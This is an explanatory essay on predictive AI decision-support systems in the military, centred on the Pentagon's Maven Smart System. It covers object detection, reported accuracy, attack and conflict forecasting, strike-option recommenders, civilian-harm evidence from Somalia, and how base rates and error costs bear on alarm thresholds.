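# Predictive AI in military decision support: how it works, biased data, cyber attack, and nuclear and WMD decisions

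## What a predictive decision-support system is

Predictive AI for military decision support is software that estimates something a commander does not know and gives the estimate to the person who has to act on it. The estimate may be about the present (is the shape in this satellite image a missile launcher?) or the future (will insurgents attack this road tomorrow?). Armed forces want this software mostly because their satellites, drones and radars collect far more data than analysts can examine. A well-documented example is the Maven Smart System, which the company Palantir builds for the US Department of Defense and which American forces used for targeting in the 2026 war with Iran.

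A predictive model outputs a label, a score or a probability based on past cases for which somebody supplied the answer. Military versions are typically narrow, meaning that developers build each one for a single defined task and it won't work on other tasks. A detector that finds trucks in overhead video won't work on a radar trace, and it can't tell whether the driver is a soldier.

A decision-support system is the software around such models that gives analysis, predictions or recommendations to a person who makes the decision. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) dates these systems to the 1970s, when they relied on intricate decision trees. More recently, developers have trained them on data instead of writing the rules by hand. The paper places them within the standard military "observe, orient, decide, act" loop. They are used mainly in the first two steps, to sort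 raw intelligence and assemble a picture of who is where, and can then generate and rank options for the "decide" step.

Generative AI differs from predictive AI, though the same products now contain both. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, writes new text. It does this by predicting one fragment of a word at a time, but the user gets a paragraph. The difference matters most when someone checks the output. Testers can count how often a predictive output such as "Truck, 0.83" is right about the truck. A summary of forty intelligence reports is harder to check, because it can leave out the most important report even if every sentence is accurate.

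A decision-support system only gives advice, whereas an autonomous weapon, once a person has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Separate rules govern autonomous weapons. The same object detector could be part of either system, so the distinction depends on what happens to the output, not on the model. Wood and colleagues argue from cases like this that a criticism of one type of military AI often fails to apply to another, and that people should name the system they mean. That seems right, and it applies even within Maven, a name that covers several types of system.

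Other countries are doing this too. Ukrainian forces received target coordinates from Maven in 2022, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*, and the company Clearview AI has offered Ukraine its facial recognition. +972 Magazine reported in 2024 that the Israeli army used a system named Lavender to score people in Gaza as suspected militants, a description the army disputes. The public evidence on China is largely purchasing records. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found contracts for intelligence analysis and target recognition in these records (*Harnessed Lightning*, 2021). Russian practice is the hardest to establish. The state agency TASS reported in 2022 that the defence ministry had set up a department for AI, but claims about what Russian forces have fielded come largely from officials and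 manufacturers.

### From sensor to commander

Before a model can identify a vehicle in drone video for a commander, people have to label objects in older footage. They draw a box around each object and attach a label such as "truck" or "tank". According to Tom's Hardware, Maven's vision models were trained on millions of labelled images. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its output matches those labels as closely as possible. The model learns the categories only from the labels, so if the labellers couldn't tell a fuel truck from a missile carrier, the model will have trouble telling them apart too.

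When the new frame arrives, the model outputs a class and a score for each region that might hold an object, such as "truck, 0.83". The software draws a box around a region only if its score is above a threshold someone has chosen, say 0.7. An object that scores 0.65 may never appear on anybody's screen.

On Maven's display, yellow boxes mark potential targets, while blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) describes a public demonstration in March 2026 in which Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, showed the next steps. With a few clicks, the operator turns an object on the map into a formal detection and moves it into a workflow. The platform then proposes courses of action, including which aircraft or other asset should strike. A person selects one,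 and the order to carry it out goes through the same system.

Palantir says that its software makes no lethal decisions and that humans remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, according to the Reuters story behind Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026). Even if so, the commander who approves a strike may see only a symbol and a label instead of the original image. Both the symbol and the label depend on a threshold that someone else set.

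### Counting the errors

Suppose a detector examines 1,000 image tiles, 50 of which contain a military vehicle. These numbers are invented, but any real test of a detector produces a table of this form.

| | Vehicle present | No vehicle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| No alarm | 10 | 930 | 940 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The 20 alarms over empty ground are false positives, and the 10 vehicles the detector missed are false negatives. Precision is the share of alarms that are right, here 40 of 60, or 67%. Recall is the share of real cases that the detector finds, here 40 of 50, or 80%. The base rate is the share of everything examined that is what the detector is looking for, here 50 of 1,000, or 5%.

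Precision matters more to an officer about to order a strike, because acting on a false positive means striking something else, while recall matters more to a convoy that wants warning of an ambush. Moving the threshold trades one for the other. Raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 might leave the same detector with 25 correct alarms and 5 false ones, which increases precision to 83% but reduces recall to 50%. Precision also falls as the base rate falls, even if the detector stays the same.

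Calibration is a separate property that measures how closely a model's stated probabilities match how often the predicted thing happens. If the model is well calibrated, about 80% of the tiles with a score near 0.8 contain a vehicle. Raw scores are often poorly calibrated. A detector can rank tiles in a sensible order even when only half of the tiles it scores near 0.8 contain a vehicle. This does little harm if the score is only compared with a threshold that someone tuned on test data, but it does much more harm if a screen shows "80%" to a person who takes it literally.

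### What is inside Maven

Maven's narrow predictors are its computer-vision models, which pick out things like military vehicles, buildings and weapons stockpiles in imagery. They are the oldest part of Maven, and precision and recall apply more directly to them than to the rest of the system.

A decision-support system also fuses data from different sources. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) describes a platform that combines detections from drone video and satellite imagery with troop records, logistics and supply data. Fusion doesn't have to involve prediction. Putting a detected truck, a friendly unit's reported position and a no-strike list on one map mostly requires matching formats, times and coordinates. Fusion can still introduce errors, such as showing one truck as two because it was reported twice, or keeping an old record of a building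 on the map after the building has changed hands.

Wood and colleagues describe a related Palantir product, MetaConstellation, which gives an idea of how the layers fit together. Vision models find and track objects, language-processing models go through text, rules that the user writes trigger notifications, and the top layer is a box where the user can type questions in plain English. Their description relies heavily on Palantir's own claims, and they warn that journalists often repeat the company's marketing without much scrutiny.

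Maven also has an "AI Asset Tasking Recommender", which, according to Tom's Hardware, proposes the weapons platform and munition for each target. That description doesn't make clear whether the recommender learned from past cases or optimises over range, payload and availability. The difference affects how one would test it, since only a learned recommender inherits the errors of old decisions.

Maven began using language models later. Bloomberg (2026) reported that it had integrated Claude, Anthropic's language model, and was in wide use in operations against Iran. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on Project Maven, says in GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) that language models raised the number of targets from about 1,000 a day to 5,000. They most likely did so by speeding up the reading and writing around each target,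 not the detection of objects in images, but she gives no breakdown of her figures. Officials cited in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) say the system processes about 6 million pages a day.

The language model also comes from a separate supplier, Anthropic, which the Pentagon deemed a supply-chain risk in early 2026 during a dispute over the guardrails on its AI. Reuters noted that this could complicate wider adoption of Maven. Maven is separate from GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for general-purpose AI tools, which offers products from Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026).

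### From drone footage to program of record

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in April 2017 to apply machine learning to drone surveillance footage. According to Stanley, the motive was that people who stare at a screen for 16 hours get tired and miss things. Google was the first technology partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir took over and built a full command-and-control platform around the detection models.

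Around 2022 the Pentagon began to split Project Maven, moving most of it to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses imagery, and the Chief Digital and AI Office. The NGA's share became a program of record in 2023 under the name "Maven", according to a Palantir press release cited in DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026). The Maven Smart System, the platform that Palantir supplies, did not gain that status for another three years. Its first large contract, in May 2024, was worth up to $480 million and initially covered five US combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations by region or function. A year later the Pentagon raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion. By March 2026 every combatant command used the platform, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI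 Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

On 9 March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg signed a memo ordering officials to make the Maven Smart System a program of record by the end of September. A program of record has its own line in the defence budget and a place in the Pentagon's five-year spending plan, which makes it about as permanent as a military program gets. Feinberg also moved oversight from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency to the Chief Digital and AI Office and future contracting to the Army, and he promised "rigorous testing and evaluation standards". Emelia Probasco of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told DefenseScoop that the platform had lacked formal user training because it wasn't a program of record. She also thinks it grew quickly because it had so little structure, and worries that the new status could stifle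 that growth.

A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop of a different concern, that the new status could move Maven from showing commanders a shared picture towards being a platform through which they command. The official considers these fundamentally different things.

It isn't clear that Maven's transition to a program of record has fully taken effect. The Pentagon's budget request suggests that it is going ahead, though the request doesn't show that the money was appropriated. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027* (2026) reports a request for over $1.5 billion to widen access to Maven, and officials attributed the increase in the wider command-software budget to the transition. On 24 November, eight weeks after the deadline, Vincent's *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (2026) still described a directive to "mature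 the platform into a formal program of record". By then Maven was under the Super Intelligence Office, the new name of the Chief Digital and AI Office, and Pentagon spokespeople declined to confirm who directed the program. News reports that already call Maven a program of record seem to rely on the March order, and no public confirmation that the status is in force has come to light.

### How large it is

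Maven is now used well beyond targeting. Stanley lists logistics, force readiness and budgeting among its uses, and he has said it replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, according to Croxton (2026), *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*. Every Marine Corps command has been able to have accounts since 1 October 2026. The published figures on Maven's size come from different people and don't all measure the same thing. Officials gave the newest figures on users and strikes at a September conference, reported in Harper (2026), *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*.

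| What | Figure | Who states it |
|---|---|---|
| Data feeds | more than 150 | Palantir, in Tom's Hardware |
| Data feeds | more than 179 | Katrina Manson, in GZERO Media |
| Data feeds | "thousands of discrete data streams" | Pentagon budget documents, in DefenseScoop |
| Users | more than 20,000 active | Tom's Hardware |
| Users | about 50,000 in January 2026, over 100,000 by September | James Mazol, deputy undersecretary of defense, in Harper |
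| Targets processed | 1,000 a day, then 5,000 with language models | Katrina Manson, in GZERO Media |
| Targeting recommendations | up to 1,000 an hour | Frank Whitworth, NGA director, in Tom's Hardware |
| Targets struck in Iran | more than 2,000 in the first 96 hours | Defense Department officials, in Terrill |
| Targets struck in Iran | 13,000 in 38 days | Cameron Stanley, in Harper |

Counting every drone separately could explain the gap between 179 feeds and "thousands" of streams. The user figures are harder to reconcile, unless Mazol counts everyone with an account and the lower number covers only people who log in regularly.

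The number of targets the system can propose is different from the number the military hit. Stanley's 13,000 strikes in 38 days average about 340 a day, far fewer than Manson's 5,000 or the 24,000 a day that Whitworth's hourly rate would produce if the system ran constantly at full capacity. This gap doesn't show that people rejected the rest. Whitworth was describing capacity, Manson's targets may include some that nobody meant to strike that day, and Stanley said only that Maven "helped" with the 13,000. Nearly all of these numbers originally come from officials who run the program or the company that sells it, and they measure volume, not how often the detections were correct.

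## What the systems predict and how often they are right

How often a predictive model can be right depends a lot on what it is trained to predict. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) separate predictions that rest on physical laws, such as where a shell will land, from predictions about what people will do. They write that nobody has accurate models or directly observed data for human behavior, so the answer to a question like "What will the enemy do?" stays partly uncertain however good the software gets.

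On that view, recognising a tank in a photograph should be the easiest of the jobs armed forces give these systems, because somebody can check whether the tank is there. Forecasting an insurgent attack should be harder. Recommending what a commander should do is the hardest to test, because nobody can see what the rejected options would have led to.

### Finding objects in images

A detector takes in an image, usually a frame of drone video or a tile of a satellite image, and learns from examples that people have labelled by hand. Training one algorithm might take 10,000 labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven. The model is a neural network, a large set of adjustable numbers arranged in layers. Early layers respond to edges and textures, and later layers to combinations of them, such as a turret with a barrel.

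In one common design, the network lays a grid over the image and considers several candidate boxes at each grid point, some tall and some wide. For every candidate it outputs four numbers that shift and resize the box to fit whatever is inside, plus a score for each class. This produces thousands of candidates, and dozens of them may cover the same truck. The software keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes any others that overlap it heavily, and repeats this with the boxes that remain.

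Testing a detector requires a rule for when a predicted box counts as correct. The usual rule is based on "intersection over union", which is the area where the predicted box and the human-drawn box overlap, divided by the total area they cover together. Testers often require at least 0.5. Suppose a truck fills a box of 10 by 10 pixels. If a predicted box of the same size is two pixels too far left, the boxes share 80 pixels out of 120, which gives 0.67 and counts as a hit. If it is four pixels too far left, they share 60 out of 140, which gives 0.43 and counts as a miss, even though an analyst would say the software had found the truck. An accuracy figure therefore depends on this cut-off as well as on the threshold and the choice of test images, and the public figures for Maven generally come without any of the three.

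### Maven's reported accuracy

Almost all published figures on Maven's accuracy come from one reporter, Manson. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) and *Point, click, destroy* take some from her book. *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarises an Intercept article that cites the book. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* relays a story she wrote for Bloomberg in February 2024. The exception is Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, which relies on the news site Defense One. Kraus raises the possibility that officials gave Manson a curated view of the project, though the figures she reports are unflattering.

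| When and where | Figure | What it seems to measure | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2017, Middle East | about 80% correct after a week of trials | unclear | Trajectory Magazine |
| From December 2017, Somalia | more than half of detections wrong | precision below 50% | Kraus |
| First models, in new terrain (no date) | below 30%, at times below 10% | unclear | Bot Mutiny |
| Afghanistan (no date) | 70% | unclear | *Point, click, destroy* |
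| Philippines (no date) | 30%, for models that reached 70% in Afghanistan | unclear | *Point, click, destroy* |
| US tests published in February 2024 | about 60% for Maven, 84% for human analysts | probably recall | *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* |
| Ukraine, "long after" Maven's deployment there | ten false detections per square kilometre | false positives by area | *Point, click, destroy* |

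The 80% and the Somalia figure date from roughly the same time, and both could be true. The Middle East trials used video from one type of small drone, the ScanEagle. Their results started at about 60%, and the developers updated the software several times during the trials. In Somalia, special operators found the software useless and disconnected it. The early algorithms labelled clouds as flying school buses, and in Afghanistan the following year they mistook trees for people and rocks for buildings. The operators in Somalia later found, with a contractor's help, that the models could sometimes pick out people and vehicles.

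The 2024 tests are the only ones in the table that compare Maven with people. Analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps did considerably better than Maven. If the figures are recall, the analysts missed 16 of every 100 objects and Maven missed 40. But these tests are well over two years old, and no newer public comparison has been found. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, reports that the platform's performance "has improved dramatically" since the corps's 2023–24 exercises, but doesn't give an accuracy rate.

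The software is much faster than human analysts. Just before one American drone strike, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view. When the team later ran Maven on the same video, the software detected the man in under a second. Kraus describes a live raid in which an algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed. These are anecdotes, and successes are more likely than failures to be retold. Still, they suggest that a detector with worse overall accuracy than an analyst can be useful alongside one, since the two seem to miss different things.

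The drop from 70% to 30% between Afghanistan and the Philippines is probably the most informative comparison in the table, because it involves the same models. In the Philippines, people stood in front of thick green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. This problem, called distribution shift, matters most when testers decide whether a system is ready for a new place. It also occurred in Ukraine in 2022, where the models struggled with snow and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. According to *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), the Americans gathered more satellite imagery, pressed companies such as Microsoft for better algorithms, and retrained the models overnight using images of the long column of tanks heading for Kyiv. That worked well enough for them to start passing locations to the Ukrainians, but it required a steady supply of fresh images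 of the targets. It also seems to have required the team to discard most of its algorithms, since it cut more than 1,500 to about two dozen for use in Ukraine.

At a rate of ten false detections per square kilometre, a square 20 kilometres on each side would contain 4,000 of them. An analyst would have to look at each one, but could dismiss many at a glance.

Correctly detecting a vehicle may not establish whether the people inside are fighters. *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars (Shabibi, 2026), recounts the 2019 raid in Syria on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Maven detected a vehicle nearby that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A survivor named Barakat told NPR that he and two friends, both killed, were farm labourers driving home from work at an olive press. The US military rejected his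 claim of harm and never released the results of a second review. If Barakat's account is right, Maven still detected the vehicle correctly, but nobody had trained it to predict whether the people inside were fighters.

### Forecasting attacks

An attack forecaster takes in indicators about a place, such as the weather and recent violence, and outputs a probability of attack or an alert for that place over a given period. It is usually a statistical or machine-learning classifier, trained on past indicators labeled with records of whether an attack followed.

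The best-known military example is Raven Sentry, which a small group of American intelligence officers built with Silicon Valley engineers in Afghanistan from 2019, as US troops were leaving and taking their sources of information with them. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, cite it as evidence that militaries have already tried using such tools to anticipate an adversary's aggression. The fullest account is *Raven Sentry* (2024) by Thomas Spahr, an Army colonel who served on the intelligence staff there. The system used unclassified data: records of past attacks, news reports, social media posts, commercial satellite images and weather. Some of the patterns were quite simple. Attacks were more likely when the temperature was above 4°C, when the moon was less than 30% illuminated and when it wasn't raining.

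Spahr reports that the system had reached about 70% accuracy by October 2020. He considered it about as accurate as human analysts and much faster. The figure is hard to interpret because it could be precision or recall. Precision would mean that an attack followed 70% of the alerts, which doesn't measure how many attacks came without an alert. Recall would mean that 70% of attacks had an alert beforehand, which the system could have achieved by sending alerts constantly.

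The size of the area and the length of the period matter just as much. If insurgents attack something in a province in nine weeks out of ten, a forecast of "an attack this week" would be right 90% of the time without any model. If a single district centre comes under attack on one day in a hundred, a forecast of "no attack today" would be 99% accurate but useless, because it would miss every attack. A system whose daily alerts for that centre were right even 20% of the time would be very good, since alerts issued at random would be right about 1% of the time. So 70% could be impressive or poor, depending on facts that the headline figure leaves out. A fair test would compare the system with a simple rule, such as predicting attacks in the same places as last month.

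Acting on a forecast also makes its accuracy harder to measure. Suppose an alert leads a commander to reinforce an outpost, and the insurgents call off their attack because of the reinforcements. The alert would then be recorded as a false alarm, even though it helped prevent an attack. The withdrawal of August 2021 ended Raven Sentry about ten months after the 70% figure, which left little time to study this problem.

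Raven Sentry had decades of attacks in Afghanistan to learn from. Manson suggests in her conversation with Bateman that AI's "predictive patterns" could help the US tell when a Chinese military exercise around Taiwan is cover for an invasion. A model built for this would have many exercises to learn from but no invasions. It could learn what a normal exercise looks like and flag departures from it, which might be useful, but nobody could measure how often its invasion warnings are right.

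### Forecasting wars

Academic researchers have tested conflict forecasts much more openly than armed forces have. The Violence Early-Warning System (ViEWS), based at Uppsala University in Sweden, predicts monthly deaths in armed conflict for whole countries and for grid cells about 55 kilometres across. Its inputs include past violence and political and economic data, and its labels are death counts from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program. Many of its models are ensembles of decision trees, which combine the output of hundreds of simple yes-or-no rules.

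In 2020 ViEWS asked outside teams to forecast changes in the level of violence in Africa from October 2020 to March 2021. The teams submitted their forecasts before the events, and an independent committee judged them. One of the scoring rules gave an extra penalty for getting the direction wrong, such as forecasting a decline before an escalation. *United They Stand* (Vesco and colleagues, 2022) reports that combining the entries gave better forecasts than the average entry gave alone. This gain is real but modest, and it doesn't show that the combined forecasts were good enough to act on.

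Countries at war this month are usually at war next month, and most peaceful places stay peaceful, so "no change" is a strong forecast. A model can therefore score well overall while missing every new war, which is what a government most wants to know about. The organisers of the second competition, in 2023–24, asked for a full range of possible death tolls with a probability for each, instead of a single best guess. Unlike a single number, this format lets a forecaster say that a country will most likely stay quiet but has a 2% chance of thousands of deaths.

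Testing ViEWS on real future events also guards against leakage, an error in which information from the test data gets into training, so the model has in effect seen some of the answers. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science*, re-examined 12 papers on predicting civil war. Four of the papers claimed that modern machine learning greatly outperformed logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method, and all four had leakage.

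The most common error involved missing data. Country records have many gaps, and researchers fill them with estimates based on the values they do have. If they fill the gaps in the training and test data together, the estimates can contain information about the outcomes the model is supposed to predict. Another paper used input variables that were partly stand-ins for civil war itself. Once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected these errors, the complex models did not perform meaningfully better than logistic regression.

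This shows that a published accuracy figure can be wrong even when anyone can check the code and data. Accuracy claims for a military forecasting system that its developers tested in secret deserve at least as much suspicion. Logistic regression still does better than chance, so conflict is at least somewhat predictable.

### Recommending courses of action

A recommender takes in the positions of friendly and enemy forces, the weapons available and the commander's aim, and outputs options, often ranked. According to CSIS, users of the Maven Smart System can compare strike options by time to strike, distance and fuel. Some of this is arithmetic, which software can do without learning from past cases.

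Models that recommend battle plans are harder to train and test than models that recognize tanks in photographs, because records of past battles don't identify the best plan. The records show how the chosen plan turned out, but not how the alternatives would have done. Developers can train a model to imitate past commanders, including their mistakes, or have it search for options that score well in a simulation, but those options are only as reliable as the simulation. Testers usually end up asking experts whether an option looks workable.

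The US Air Force tested AI decision tools in its 2025 DASH experiments (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In DASH-2, six company teams and one Air Force software team built tools for matching aircraft and weapons to targets, and battle managers worked on simulated problems with and without the tools. The Air Force reported that the tools gave recommendations in under ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as people working alone. Two of the companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems within an hour. The Air Force said the tools' error rate was about the same as people's.

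That works out at 300 options per problem, more than any battle manager will read. If a person and the software each get 10% of options wrong, a person who writes three will usually have no flawed ones, but software that writes 300 will have about 30. Whether the battle manager reads flawed options then depends on how well the software ranks them.

In DASH-3, later in 2025, the tools generated plans up to 90% faster than people, who took around 19 minutes. The Air Force judged 97% of the best tool's options to be viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the human ones. This is the strongest published evidence that software can plan better than people in at least one setting. But the comparison is between the best of several tools, picked after the results were in, and the human planners as a group. It is also odd that professionals would produce unworkable plans about half the time.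 Perhaps the problems were unusually complicated or the planners were badly rushed. In either case, the gap could be smaller in ordinary operations.

Major General Robert Claude, an officer involved in the Air Force's battle-management work, was more cautious about an earlier trial. He told reporters in September 2025 that the machines produced options much faster, but that the options weren't necessarily all completely viable. "Viable" here means that the judges accepted a plan on paper, and no one has tested whether the plans win more battles.

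### Whether using predictions improves results

The case for military prediction rests partly on efficiency. According to an assessment that CSIS quotes, the 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of the main American cell for urgent targets in the 2003 Iraq war. The corps used about 20 people, while the earlier cell had more than 2,000. The comparison may overstate the gain, since one was an exercise and the other was a war, but a hundredfold difference in staff would still be large after a sizable correction.

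Supporters also argue that better information saves lives. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul, carried out without Maven, killed ten civilians. One member of the Maven team later claimed that they would have lived if Google's resistance hadn't delayed the use of AI on drone video. Palantir likewise calls its technology critical to protecting civilians. The argument is plausible for a case like the shepherd's, where faster detection might stop a strike. But commanders who can find targets faster may also strike more of them. Kraus weighs both possibilities and considers the net effect on civilian deaths unclear.

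In November 2026, Airwars and The Intercept tried to examine outcomes directly. Shabibi compared alleged US strikes in Somalia in the two years before Maven arrived there in December 2017 with those in the two years after. The numbers below come from Bot Mutiny's account of the comparison.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
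| Strikes reported to have harmed civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Minimum deaths more than tripled, mostly because the number of strikes grew 2.4-fold, from 64 to 153. Minimum deaths per strike rose by about a third, from 0.39 to 0.52. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, from one in seven (about nine strikes) to one in five (about 31), but a difference of that size between such small groups could easily be chance.

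The bigger problem is that the rules for strikes changed around the same time. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities. According to The Intercept (2020), this removed a rule that had required near certainty that a strike wouldn't injure or kill noncombatants. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. An earlier article in The Intercept (2025) said that attacks in Somalia tripled after Trump relaxed the targeting rules, which is about the same increase attributed to a different cause. The "before" period also mixes the old and new rules, because about nine of its 24 months came after the change.

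It is unclear how much the forces in Somalia used Maven in the early months, because the operators had unplugged it. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes involved AI, which, according to the Intercept article, makes it nearly impossible to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw conclusions. The death counts are also disputed. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates 91 to 167 civilian deaths over the whole campaign since 2007, while US forces have confirmed five.

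The study concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, and for Somalia that conclusion holds. The study can't show that Maven caused more civilian deaths, and it doesn't claim to. To find out whether it did, researchers would need a record of every strike that shows whether a model's detection contributed to it. They could then compare similar strikes, under the same rules, with and without the software. The Pentagon presumably has much of this information, but outside researchers can't make the comparison until it releases some.

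The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay give a reason to expect mixed results (*Prediction and Judgment*, 2022). They argue that AI makes prediction cheaper, and that when something gets cheaper, the things people use with it become more valuable, as cheap cars made roads more valuable. For prediction, those things are the data it is built from and judgement, by which they mean deciding what one wants and how bad each kind of mistake would be. They therefore expect AI to make armed forces depend more on people and good data, and to give an enemy more reason to corrupt the data.

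One theory sorts military tasks by whether the data are good and whether the judgement is clear. Where both hold, as in routine logistics, automation should work. Where the data are good but the judgement is difficult, the theory predicts that people and machines will work together. Where the judgement is clear but the data are poor, the danger is premature automation, and where both are lacking, people should make the decision. Maven's history fits this fairly well. Its models improved in Ukraine after a great effort to collect images, and failed in places where nobody had made that effort. One objection is that the theory describes what militaries need, which may differ from what they do. If judgement becomes more valuable but commanders get less time to exercise it, they could make more bad decisions.

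*Against Predictive Optimization* (2024), by Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and colleagues, is more critical. It examines the use of machine learning to predict what individuals will do and then make decisions about them based on those predictions. Wang and colleagues studied eight civilian uses, such as predicting whether a defendant will commit another crime, and set out seven objections that apply across them. Some have already come up in this section, including that what a model predicts often differs from what decision-makers care about, and that social outcomes are hard to predict accurately. They argue that anyone who wants to use such a system should have to answer the objections first.

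Their critique applies most directly to scoring people as suspects. It has little force against a tank detector, which identifies what is there now and doesn't predict anyone's conduct. Attack forecasting falls somewhere between. Raven Sentry predicted events at places, so objections about fairness to individuals mostly don't apply to it, but another of the seven objections does. Even an accurate prediction of what will happen if nobody intervenes doesn't show which intervention would help. A commander who knows that insurgents will probably attack a district centre on a dark, dry night still doesn't know whether sending another platoon would prevent the attack, move it to the next district or expose more soldiers to it.

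## Setting the alarm threshold when targets are rare

In the earlier vehicle-detector example, one image tile in 20 held a vehicle. When an armed force or intelligence agency searches a whole population for a few suspects, the base rate may be one in a thousand or one in a million. At such low rates, most of a model's alarms can be false even if it misclassifies very few of the people it examines.

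Suppose a system scores one million people, of whom 1,000 are real targets. Its recall is 90%, so it flags 900 of the targets. Its false-positive rate is 1%, so it also wrongly flags 9,990 of the 999,000 people who aren't targets. Only 900 of the 10,890 alarms are right, a precision of about 8%.

This model classifies 99% of people correctly, but software that never raised an alarm would classify 99.9% correctly. The false-positive rate, which is the share of non-targets the model flags, is easy to confuse with the share of alarms that are false. Here the false-positive rate is 1%, but 92% of alarms are false.

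### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the precision for any base rate. In words, the probability that an alarm is right equals the share of people who are targets and get flagged, divided by the share of people who get flagged at all. In symbols, with T for "target" and A for "alarm":

$$P(T \mid A) = \frac{P(A \mid T)\,P(T)}{P(A \mid T)\,P(T) + P(A \mid \text{not } T)\,P(\text{not } T)}$$

The vertical bar means "given". P(T) is the base rate, P(A | T) is the recall and P(A | not T) is the false-positive rate. In the example, the numerator is 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.0009, and the denominator is 0.0009 + (0.01 × 0.999) = 0.01089. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.083, or about 8%.

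The rule is easier to use with odds. An alarm multiplies the odds that someone is a target by recall divided by the false-positive rate, which is 90 here. The odds start at 1 to 999 and rise to 90 to 999, or roughly 1 to 11. The alarm is strong evidence, but the starting odds are so low that the person is still probably not a target.

A second check with the same error rates would multiply the odds by 90 again, to about 8 to 1, and raise precision to 89%. Recall would fall to 81%, because a target would have to trigger both checks. These figures hold only if the two checks' errors are independent. If both use the same phone records, someone wrongly flagged by the first will probably be flagged by the second too, and precision will rise much less than calculated.

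Another way to raise precision is to search a smaller group. If other intelligence narrowed the million people to 10,000 who included all the targets, the same error rates would give 900 correct alarms and 90 false ones. In practice the false-positive rate would probably rise too, because the non-targets left in the group would resemble the targets more closely.

### What moving the threshold does

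The next table shows four possible thresholds for the same invented system.

| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 99% | 5% | 990 | 49,950 | 2% |
| 0.70 | 90% | 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 0.90 | 70% | 0.1% | 700 | 999 | 41% |
| 0.97 | 40% | 0.01% | 400 | 100 | 80% |

Raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 misses 200 more targets and spares almost 9,000 innocent people. Lowering it from 0.70 to 0.50 adds 40,050 people to the list, of whom only 90 are targets. That is about one in 445, compared with one in 50 (2% precision) for the list as a whole. A list's overall precision therefore doesn't describe the people who only just made it onto the list, whose treatment depends on where the threshold is set.

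### Choosing it by the cost of each error

Let p be the probability that a particular person is a target. Acting on an innocent person has a cost, C_FP, and failing to act on a target has another, C_FN. If correct decisions cost nothing, the expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × C_FP and the expected cost of not acting is p × C_FN. Acting is the better choice when

$$p > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP} + C_{FN}}$$

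If acting on an innocent person is as bad as missing a target, the probability p that the person is a target has to exceed 50% to justify acting. If it is nine times as bad, p has to exceed 90%.

The right threshold depends on what happens after the alarm. Suppose an alarm only sends a file to an analyst, and missing a target is 100 times as bad as wasting a review. Then anyone with more than about a 1% probability of being a target is worth reviewing, and 0.70 is the best of the four settings. If the two errors are equally bad, 0.97 is best. Suppose instead that an alarm leads to a strike, and killing an innocent person is ten times as bad as letting a target go. A strike then requires a 91% probability that the person is a target, and none of the four settings is good enough. Even at 0.97, the harm from 100 false alarms outweighs the benefit of 400 correct ones.

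So a threshold that is sensible for choosing whom to investigate can be indefensible for choosing whom to attack. This is a practical danger because people can start using a list for a new purpose without changing the software.

The rule needs calibrated probabilities, not raw scores. Some people will also object to assigning a numerical value to an innocent life. I think their discomfort is justified, but they can't avoid the problem, since any threshold implies such a value.

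An officer who attacks when a target is 90% likely to be real implicitly treats a wrongful attack as at most nine times as bad as missing a real target.

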